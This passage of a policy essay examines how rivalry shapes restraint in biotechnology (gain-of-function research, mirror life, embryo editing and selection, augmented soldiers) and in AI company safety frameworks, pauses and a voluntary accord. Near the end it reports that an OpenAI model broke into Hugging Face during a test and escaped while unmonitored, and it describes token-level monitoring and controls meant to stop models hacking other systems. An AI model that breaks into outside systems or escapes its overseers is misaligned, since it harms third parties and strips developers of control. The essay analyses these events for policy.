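| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Yes | Nobody tried it. Stalin would probably have continued | Nobody abstained. York's estimates suggest a small military cost |
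| German atomic bomb | No, only fairly small-scale research after 1942 | The Allies did not hold back. Germany dropped its own bomb effort for practical reasons, and they did not know | The Allies would not have faced a German bomb. Germany surrendered before the American one was ready |

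## How competition enters biotechnology safety decisions

Nixon gave up weapons that American forces could already have used, but most decisions about dangerous biotechnology today concern research, much of it done for peaceful reasons. Governments pay for some of this research and permit the rest, so holding back can mean anything from withdrawing a grant to passing a criminal law. Rivalry with China has affected these decisions unevenly. It did not stop the United States from giving up its riskiest pathogen research, but it features heavily in arguments about enhanced soldiers, where public evidence of what China is doing is thinnest.

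### Gain-of-function research

In 2011 laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Defenders say such experiments could show which mutations to watch for in nature and help researchers prepare vaccines. Critics reply that an escaped virus could start the kind of pandemic the researchers hope to prevent. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) leaves open whether the work can predict which pathogens will become more common. Many virologists think regulators exaggerate the danger. A biosecurity expert quoted in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) argued that the viruses evolving in "nature's gigantic lab" are far more dangerous than the research.

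Covid-19 made the dispute much more bitter. Some people believe the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, others believe it came from animals, and the question is still unsettled.

The US government stopped funding some gain-of-function experiments from 2014 to 2017, then began reviewing them case by case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, a broader review policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. In the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), he also directed them to end federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in China and in countries with weak oversight, and to suspend such funding in the United States until they had written new rules, which were due within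 120 days.

The rules came out more than ten months after their deadline. In September 2025, Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed and that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, still seemed to be paying for risky virology. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared in July 2026. It bars federal funding for work that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade immunity or reviving an extinct one. A new independent board reviews borderline projects, and scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

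The ban applies only to federal funding. Universities that take federal funds must report privately funded experiments of this kind, while companies that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Trump had wanted a strategy for private research, with any necessary legislation, by November 2025. In July 2026, officials were still promising that a working group would explore the options.

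Scientists complain that the new definitions are vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told *Science* that the policy could turn out too permissive or too restrictive (*New U.S. rules on risky pathogen research draw mixed reviews*, 2026). About half of the 40 projects that NIH suspended in 2025 involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics. Some others study antibodies without using pathogens directly. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, all the flagged work will remain paused until the agency sets its own requirements. Agencies had until about mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and universities have until January 2027 to set up review committees.

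#### Where rivalry came in

The policy encourages every country to stop research that makes pathogens more dangerous, but it ends American funding for that research whether or not China and other countries stop. Trump has opposed restrictions on AI because they would give China an edge, but the order mentions China mainly as a place where an accident might happen. The order also commits the United States to remaining the global leader in biotechnology, as the US commission on the subject had urged, so Trump evidently didn't think this lead depended on making pathogens more dangerous.

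Opponents of a ban do cite competition between nations. In December 2024, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) and 14 other organisations warned Congress that a blanket ban would reduce American leadership in science and leave soldiers exposed to enemies' biological weapons. The second point has some force because a country may need to understand a threat to defend against it, but such work can also look like preparation for an attack. The 2026 policy makes a small concession to defence by letting officials ask for a review within 30 days if borderline research is critical to national security, but they still can't fund anything that meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

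#### Whether the work moves abroad

There is little systematic evidence for or against the view that restrictions merely push research into foreign laboratories with weaker safety rules. The best-known example is bat coronavirus research in Wuhan, which NIH helped fund through an American non-profit organisation. The grant began in June 2014, four months before NIH paused similar work at home, and continued during the pause, so the pause did not send the work to China. Scientists still disagree about whether the Wuhan experiments counted as gain-of-function research.

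The arithmetic is the same as for couples who go abroad for embryo editing. If three in ten projects moved abroad and the rest stopped, the total danger would rise only if the projects that moved became more than about three times as dangerous. That is possible, since before the pandemic researchers in Wuhan did some of their coronavirus work at biosafety level 2, with fewer precautions than many American virologists would have used. The share of projects that move matters just as much, and it is probably low for work that relies on American grants, because the new rules also stop agencies from funding the same experiments overseas.

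Cutting off foreign laboratories also gives the United States less influence over how they operate. Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* argues that if safety practices in China are dangerous, American scientists should work more closely with Chinese colleagues. The July policy instead bars federal money for any life sciences research in countries of concern, however harmless. Ending dangerous experiments in Wuhan reduces a risk to Americans, but it is harder to see how they become safer when the two countries' scientists also stop working together on laboratory safety.

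### Mirror life

Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026) thinks it might become possible in 10 to 30 years (*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, RAND).

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Some of the 38 had hoped to create them themselves, and most had at first doubted that there was much danger. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might multiply unnoticed inside a person, an animal or a plant. Viruses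 that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. In the worst case, it would spread through many of the world's ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

Adamala and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is uncertain, because nobody can test it without making a mirror organism. They think laboratory containment would not be enough, since accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories and someone could later remove any built-in safeguards. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but not the whole planet. The benefits seem small. Mirror molecules may work as long-lasting medicines, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell.

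Scientists mostly accepted the warning. At a 2025 biotechnology conference, "no one argued" that the benefits of creating mirror life outweigh the risks, according to a report in Science quoted in slides for the US National Academies. Researchers, funders and policymakers later signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025. The American policy of July 2026 counts making mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies can't fund it. When that policy came out, Science reported that no government had passed a law against the work.

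Scientists still disagree about where research on mirror molecules should stop. Adamala and colleagues want research on individual mirror molecules to continue, but want to prevent anyone from making a full mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes large mirror molecules, argued in Nature in 2025 against restricting the wider field over a danger he considers remote. Some scientists also think a formal ban is premature. Ireland reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that preventing mirror life is proving difficult even though nearly everyone agrees it would be a mistake.

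#### Why restraint is easier here

A mirror bacterium would be as dangerous to the country that made it as to any other. Under the LessWrong formula given earlier, building alone is worse than mutual restraint once the chance of disaster exceeds about one in a million, assuming disaster is a million times as bad as success is good.

Not building mirror bacteria is also the best choice if a rival builds them, so a government doesn't need to trust China in order to stop. A second country that made them would add another possible source of escape without protecting itself from the first. Defensive research, such as work on detection and on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, does not require living mirror cells. This almost completely undermines the third premise of the argument for building, that the home country's programme reduces the danger.

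At least three of the 38 scientists worked at Chinese institutions, which makes it harder to dismiss the warning as an American attempt to hold China back. The group also called for any research on countermeasures to be international and open, to build trust.

Restraint has required little sacrifice so far because nobody could make a mirror bacterium today. It may become harder as the necessary techniques become cheaper. Think Global Health's article on mirror life warns that once the technology exists, it is hard to see how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated attacker. Shared danger deters governments that want to survive, but not a group that wants to destroy the world. It also doesn't always restrain scientists and officials who want money, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

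### Editing embryos

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a gene, although their parents had safer ways to avoid passing on the virus. The edits did not match the natural mutation known to protect people, and they probably did not reach every cell. A third edited child was born in 2019.

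A Chinese court jailed He Jiankui for three years in December 2019 for his work on edited embryos. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison, and ethical guidelines in 2024 again ruled out clinical use. Beijing had an experienced scientist and a head start of several years if it wanted to lead the world in edited children, but it seems to have cared more about its reputation and its control over researchers.

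Like China, most countries with rules on the subject prohibit using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it, a few with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it. The United States has a less direct barrier, a budget condition that Congress has attached since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials. In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium.

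Several start-ups were moving in the other direction. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced about $30 million in funding in 2025 for research into editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. Its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company says it will not try to create a child unless research shows that editing is safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had looked at places that permit the procedure, including the United Arab Emirates. Manhattan Genomics also plans to work on correcting disease-causing mutations in embryos.

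Competition over embryo editing is mostly between companies looking for customers and for a government that will let them operate. A country that forbids it may lose a business to the United Arab Emirates, but this does not make its citizens less safe, apart from those who travel there for treatment.

### Selecting embryos and the fear of a genetic race

In embryo selection, a clinic tests several embryos from the same couple and implants the one with the best result, without altering its DNA. Doctors have long used it to avoid serious single-gene diseases. Companies such as Orchid, Nucleus and Herasight now also sell polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict conditions such as heart disease or, in some cases, intelligence. The United States has few rules limiting this, while China allows embryo testing only for medical reasons.

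Some people fear that governments will eventually compete to raise the intelligence of their populations. If China did so, other countries might feel forced to follow, even if their citizens thought it wrong. The Chinese company BGI ran a project that studied adults to find genes linked to high intelligence. The project was not selecting embryos, but a 2013 Vice article about it reported that China was already "engineering genius babies".

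Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014) made the best-known estimates of the IQ gains from embryo selection in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Choosing the best of two embryos would then add about 4 points on average, the best of ten 11.5 points, and the best of 100 nearly 19. The returns diminish because each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far.

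A spread of 7.5 points requires a score that explains about half of the variance in IQ between people. Existing scores explain much less. Embryos from the same parents differ less than people in general, which reduces the spread of their scores by a factor of √2. If a score explains a share v of the variance in IQ, the spread among a couple's embryos is 15 × √v ÷ √2. The figures in the table are this spread multiplied by how far the best of a group usually lies above its average.

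| Share of IQ differences the score explains | Best of 2 embryos | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as Shulman and Bostrom assumed | 4.2 points | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |
| 10% | 1.9 points | 3.9 points | 5.2 points |
| 5% | 1.3 points | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |

Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that selecting embryos with the genetic scores then available would add about 2.5 IQ points. They also tested a score for height in 28 large families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of them. Companies now claim larger gains in IQ. In 2024 the Guardian reported that employees of Heliospect, an American start-up, had told an undercover reporter that selection could add more than six points. No child selected this way is old enough yet to test this.

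Even six points might be optimistic in practice. A polygenic score partly reflects the home that parents with certain genes provide, and sibling embryos would all grow up in the same home. Many patients also have only a few healthy embryos, and the one with the best score may not lead to a birth.

#### How long a national gain would take

About one American baby in 40 is conceived through IVF. If all their parents selected embryos for intelligence and the children gained 4 IQ points, the average IQ of all newborns would rise by 0.1 points, and the number with an IQ above 145 would rise by about 3%. If instead a fifth of all parents selected embryos and their children gained 11.5 points, the number above 145 would be about 2.7 times as high. A government might well care about a change that large.

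A country that adopted embryo selection on a large scale would wait decades for the results. A child conceived in 2027 would be 25 in 2052 or 2053, and most scientists do their best-known work later than that. A rival could study the programme for ten years before copying it, and would then be only ten years behind in a process that takes generations. The rival would also learn of the programme early, because millions of couples can't use IVF in secret.

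New techniques could speed up embryo selection for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom considered growing eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, which would allow several generations of selection in a laboratory. They estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each of five rounds could raise IQ by up to 65 points. Nobody can yet do this safely in people, and the resulting children would still have to grow up before they could do research. Someone who expects AI to surpass human scientists within a few years therefore has almost no reason to worry that another country will use selection to produce better scientists first.

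### Augmented soldiers

Armies can enhance existing soldiers much faster than parents can produce a more intelligent generation. A stimulant works within an hour, and the US Air Force has given amphetamines to pilots on long missions. Implants that improve hearing or connect a soldier to a computer might take years to develop, but armies could use them without waiting for children to grow up.

In December 2020 the French defence ministry published its ethics committee's opinion on the "augmented soldier". The committee accepted research on drugs, implants and other ways to improve soldiers' physical and mental abilities. It opposed changes that would weaken a soldier's control over the use of force or prevent a return to civilian life, and ruled out genetic enhancement. It also warned that France should not fall behind other armies. Florence Parly, the defence minister, said France wanted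 Iron Man's armour but not Spider-Man's mutation, and that France had to prepare for countries with fewer scruples.

France renounced some enhancements regardless of what its rivals did, but kept researching others, partly because it expected rivals to develop them. Rivalry mattered more in France's decisions than in the American decision on pathogens.

The day before the opinion appeared, John Ratcliffe, the US director of national intelligence, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that China had run tests on members of its armed forces, hoping to produce soldiers with "biologically enhanced capabilities". Ratcliffe gave no details and published no evidence, and China denied the charge. The French committee had finished its opinion in September, so it was not responding to his article.

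Public evidence suggests that China's military is interested in biotechnology. In 2019 the researchers Elsa Kania and Wilson VornDick reported that Chinese military writers had discussed biotechnology, including gene editing, as a future area of warfare. In 2021 the US government restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes, citing work that included "purported brain-control weaponry". In 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese military team had put a gene from the tardigrade, a tiny animal that can survive intense radiation, into human embryonic stem cells. The cells became more resistant to radiation, and the team thought the work might one day lead to soldiers who could survive nuclear fallout.

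This is good evidence that people in the Chinese military are interested in enhancement, but it doesn't show that they have made a genetically enhanced soldier. "Human testing" could mean gene editing or a trial of a drug to keep soldiers awake, and American forces have run such drug trials too. *Cyborg Soldier 2050*, a 2019 US Army study, discussed implants in the eyes, ears and brain. A Chinese analyst could use it to make the same accusation against the United States.

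Ratcliffe may have seen much stronger secret evidence. But other governments can't weigh evidence they haven't seen, and American intelligence agencies had been badly wrong about German and Soviet programmes. France's limits make more sense than trying to match whatever China is rumoured to be doing, especially since armies can copy a useful drug fairly quickly once they know about it.

### Why rivalry matters more in some cases

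| Case | How soon a country might benefit | Who would bear most of the harm | How easy the work is to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-of-function research | Within a few years, if at all | Potentially everyone | Fairly easy |
| Mirror life | Ten years or more, with little to gain | Everyone | Probably hard now, easier later |
| Editing or selecting embryos | 25 years or more | Mostly the children | Easy in one clinic, very hard across a country |
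| Augmented soldiers | Hours for drugs, years for implants | Mostly the soldiers | Easy |

A danger that spreads to everyone gives each country its own reason to stop and a reason to care whether others stop. If American scientists stop making flu viruses more transmissible, Americans could still catch one that escaped abroad. By contrast, French soldiers who avoid a harmful implant are safe from that harm whatever China does.

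A state can more safely be the first to hold back when a technology is slow to pay off. A government has decades to respond to a rival's embryo selection programme, while a new stimulant could affect the next battle. But a fast payoff gives a state little reason to race if its rival can copy the result just as fast. The most worrying technology would be one that a state could develop in secret and that others would take years to match or defend against. Biological weapons are the use of biotechnology closest to this, and the Soviet Union built them despite having signed a treaty against them.

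### How AI changes biological risk

AI could make biological work faster and harder to monitor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (January 2026) draws on a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts. Many of them thought general-purpose chatbots could help people with less training attempt dangerous work, while specialised design tools could help experts do things they previously could not. These dangers call for different remedies. Developers can restrict what a public chatbot will discuss, but this would not affect a state with its own scientists and models.

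Tests of early models found little extra danger. In a RAND exercise in 2023 and 2024, people who planned imaginary biological attacks did no better with a language model than with the internet alone. OpenAI found that GPT-4 provided at most a mild benefit, too small to be statistically significant. But about 20 months later, OpenAI rated its o3 model a medium risk. All these models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the early results are a poor guide to the danger now. One participant at the 2025 meeting complained that the research then shaping policy was published in 2024 and tested models from 2022.

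Laboratory skill still limits what people can do with a model's advice. Experiments fail for reasons that written instructions do not cover, and biological data are often unreliable. The Federation of American Scientists warns against assuming that impressive answers will work in practice or that these obstacles will last. AI can help people work out why experiments fail, and automated laboratories may eventually do more of the manual work that now requires training.

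Under the American policy of July 2026, scientists can't use federal money to make a dangerous new pathogen, but they can use it to design biological agents on a computer, provided that no organisation from a country of concern takes part. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will set up a group to monitor AI in biology but has not banned its use in hazardous projects. There is a reasonable case for allowing this use, because the same tools help to design vaccines and drugs. But it also makes it easier for a country that has given up dangerous experiments to resume them quickly.

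In a paper in the federation's report, Hamza Chaudhry warns that states might start an arms race if they believed others were using AI to develop biological weapons, or even defences. Inspectors can look for a large factory, but a computer file is easy to hide and may have an innocent purpose. Chaudhry also notes that restrictions in one country may do little if adversaries can get the same data and models elsewhere.

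Some protections do not depend on knowing what a rival is doing. The Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, August 2026) has chapters on detecting outbreaks, tracing who caused them, and responding and recovering. An attack on a well-prepared country would achieve less, and the same preparations would help after an accident or a natural outbreak. These preparations are hard to get right. BioWatch, an American system for detecting germs in city air, raised so many false alarms over harmless natural microbes that officials lost trust in it.

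The federation also recommends that companies that make DNA to order screen their customers and orders. Screening works against terrorists and careless amateurs, whether they got their ideas from a chatbot or a textbook. It would do much less against a government that can make its own DNA. A buyer turned away in one country can also try a supplier in another. An American screening rule would reduce the danger even if China did nothing, but Americans would be safer if Chinese suppliers screened too.

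## How competition enters AI safety decisions

Governments decide most of what scientists may do with dangerous pathogens, while AI companies mostly decide for themselves how careful to be before they train or release a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on this that addresses what the company may do if a competitor is less careful.

### What the companies' rules allow

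OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines two levels of dangerous capability. A High model would make an existing danger, such as a biological attack, significantly worse, while a Critical model would create a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

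OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) announced a new clause on competitors. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

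OpenAI's reason is that a careless competitor would raise the danger for everyone and limit what OpenAI's safeguards could achieve. This reasoning makes sense for misuse, because a terrorist who can get help from a careless company's model doesn't need OpenAI's. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a second AI that might escape adds to the danger the competitor's AI already poses.

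Much also depends on what counts as a meaningful increase. Suppose a careless competitor raises the yearly chance of a severe attack from 1% to 5%, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add another 0.3 percentage points. That addition is almost a third of the original risk but only 6% of the new one, so it looks much smaller after the competitor has raised the risk. If four companies each weakened their safeguards by the same reasoning, together they would add 1.2 points.

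Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When its internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may summarise or redact what it publishes.

Google DeepMind gave itself more freedom in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some precautions do little for society unless all relevant developers take them, and that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

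Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In the first version, from September 2023, the company said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). That version allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, the policy also allowed them in response to ordinary competitors. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, though it would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

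On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

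In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". The policy now separates the precautions Anthropic will take whatever others do from the stricter ones it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic promises to delay its own work for the sake of the stricter ones only in some situations. These promises cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

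| Anthropic's situation | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of every competitor | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with a similar model can make a strong safety case | To delay until it at least matches their precautions |
| The race is close and some competitor is careless, or too secretive to judge | No promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |
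| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Most people who worry about racing have in mind a close race with a careless competitor, and Anthropic has not committed to restraint in that case. One reckless developer anywhere in the world is enough to create it. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is a conditional restraint, but it requires strong evidence about all of them, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

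Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. The criticism is largely fair, because a promise to pause matters most when competitors keep going, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it was tested in that way. But the 2024 version of the policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards in response to a careless competitor, so the promise was weaker than many people believed. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit.

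### OpenAI's pause in August

In the summer of 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI found that Astra, a model it was preparing, might be its first to reach the Critical level under its rules, in this case for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, described both developments as signs of growing risk.

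OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and put its largest training run on hold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It also began to rewrite its safety framework, most of which dated from December 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the model's Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, still under the April 2025 framework, and said the model needed stronger safeguards.

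OpenAI slowed down while in a close commercial race, although no law required it to. But it did so after an accident in which a model it had not been monitoring escaped. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what that model could do. The New York Times later reported that executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the first break-ins (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). They may have done so because of competitive pressure, or simply because they were overconfident.

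### The employees' letter and the White House accord

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their own work might have to slow down as a result, and many probably held shares that would lose value if it did. But they were asking for the means to slow down later, and an employee could support that while believing that their company had to keep up with its competitors for now.

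The White House's main response to the summer's accidents was an agreement with the companies. On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company training or deploying frontier models should have:

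- Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An outside auditor that also checks them.
- An independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary, though it leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

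The accord could ease commercial pressure a little. A company that pays for an outside auditor has less reason to fear that its competitors are avoiding that expense, and a poor audit would embarrass a company that had signed. But the accord covers only checking for problems, and responding to them is usually the expensive part of safety. If an auditor reported in the last week before a major release that the monitoring didn't work, the board committee would have to choose between a delay and a quick repair, with competitors' products already on sale. The accord also sets no limit on speed, as Gan pointed out.

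Amodei signed but told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The commercial stakes were clear that same week. According to Basu, Anthropic set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion in a leaked prospectus for investors, while warning that its technology could pose existential risks. Sam Altman said OpenAI would put off going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion privately.

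### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. It took both steps without waiting for competitors, nine months after dropping its promise to pause.

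The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate how much the six-week delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was only two or three days, about 5 to 7% of the delay's length, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate assumes that research and development continue throughout the six weeks. Anthropic's staff can keep finding better methods and testing them on smaller models, with help from its existing AI models, and the company can apply what it learns when the large training run begins. It loses some time with a stronger model, but most of the work toward the next advance continues. Stopping all research for six weeks would delay Anthropic much more.

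Six weeks of better security before a powerful model exists could still prevent a theft or an escape, regardless of when dangerous capabilities arrive. But the estimate shows that a long delay in one stage of training may do little to slow AI development. By the same estimate, Anthropic loses very little of its lead, so the delay is weak evidence that the company would accept a larger loss.

The shorter wait may have a larger effect because it recurs with every new model. Lifland estimates that if a developer kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. If six models in a row each helped to build the next, the waits would add up to 84 days, though the real delay would be shorter because older models would keep working in the meantime.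 A competitor that didn't wait might still reach these milestones first.

OpenAI responded by calling for rules that would bind everyone. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it said pacing would require "collective action among frontier labs" together with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier. By 1 December it had proposed a series of shared thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would test how well people can monitor the model, but OpenAI did not specify where the threshold would be or how a developer would pass.

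OpenAI also said that its own pause had hurt it competitively and that a laboratory holding back alone can fall behind. It decided to publish how well its models predict text over time, as a possible common measure of progress. A common measure would make a shared limit easier to apply, but it would also let competitors see how close they were, which made the race more dangerous in some of the models of competition described earlier.

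### What safety costs in lead

Scott Alexander made the best-known estimate of how much safety rules would reduce America's lead over China in AI. His 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, examined the main American proposals of the time, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These mostly required large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for dangerous capabilities and report the results.

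Alexander put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do similar testing, at $5 million and $15 million. He assumed that a large company would pay $25 million for the same work. He expected training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that the main burdens would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1%. He allowed perhaps another 1% for later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

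He compared this with an American advantage in computing power of about ten to one. If safety raised the cost of training by 2%, America could train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of 10 times. The result depends heavily on the cost of training. If the run cost $2.5 billion instead of $25 billion, $25 million of testing would be 1% of the total, and multiplying by ten to allow for friction would raise that to 10%.

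The ten-to-one figure is still fairly accurate for the two countries as a whole, since it is close to Parrack's nine to one. But the ratio between leading laboratories is much smaller, about 3.5 to one. Alexander also thought that a tenfold advantage meant a lead of one to two years, while most estimates in 2026 put Chinese models several months behind.

The 1 to 2% figure looks low for the cost of serious precautions. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks every token, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. Constantin reports that this adds about 20% to the computing power required, which is at least ten times Alexander's figure. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, and since 7 August has used it whenever Astra works with tools. Alexander's estimate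 may still hold for the laws he was discussing, because none of them required this kind of monitoring, and the 20% increase applies to only part of OpenAI's computing.

The table converts these costs into time. It assumes that the lead comes entirely from computing power and that each doubling is worth the same number of days.

| Extra cost | Tenfold advantage worth one year | Tenfold advantage worth two years | 3.5-fold advantage worth six months |
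|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 days | 6 days | 3 days |
| 20% | 29 days | 58 days | 27 days |

Even if the 20% applied to all of a company's computing, it would use up about a month of a six-month lead. That is a real loss, but America could absorb it. Several such measures together, or a long pause, would be harder to absorb.

Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points but thinks he is measuring the wrong thing. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, on his blog Strange Loop Canon, Krishnan argues that safety work slows every round of development because it is part of the company's other work, and people have to wait for approvals and coordinate with more colleagues. He compares it to Facebook's legal department, which employs about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 staff, or 2.5%, but which he thinks slows the company by far more than that. He also expects rules to grow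 over time, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of September 2001, and suspects that talented young researchers would rather work where there is less compliance.

Krishnan thinks the harm from a slowdown depends on how AI develops. If AI soon begins to improve itself and China is close behind, even a modest slowdown could be disastrous. If progress is gradual, the outcome may depend on how quickly hospitals and factories adopt AI, and a rule that affected only the training of the largest models would do little harm. He doubts that China's apparent lack of interest in superintelligence will last, partly because the head of DeepSeek believes in it. He doesn't oppose all safety rules, but he wants their supporters to say which rule they mean and how they expect AI to develop.

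OpenAI's experience supports Krishnan on one point. The biggest drawback of its safety measures in August was probably the delay to training, which wouldn't appear in a testing budget. But the delay happened because OpenAI had done too little monitoring before. Alexander had argued that small precautions can prevent a larger interruption later, and this looks like an example. Krishnan doesn't measure how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down, and he concedes that they also prevent expensive mistakes. Counting the time safety work takes but not the time it saves overstates how much it delays a company.

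### American rivals and Chinese ones

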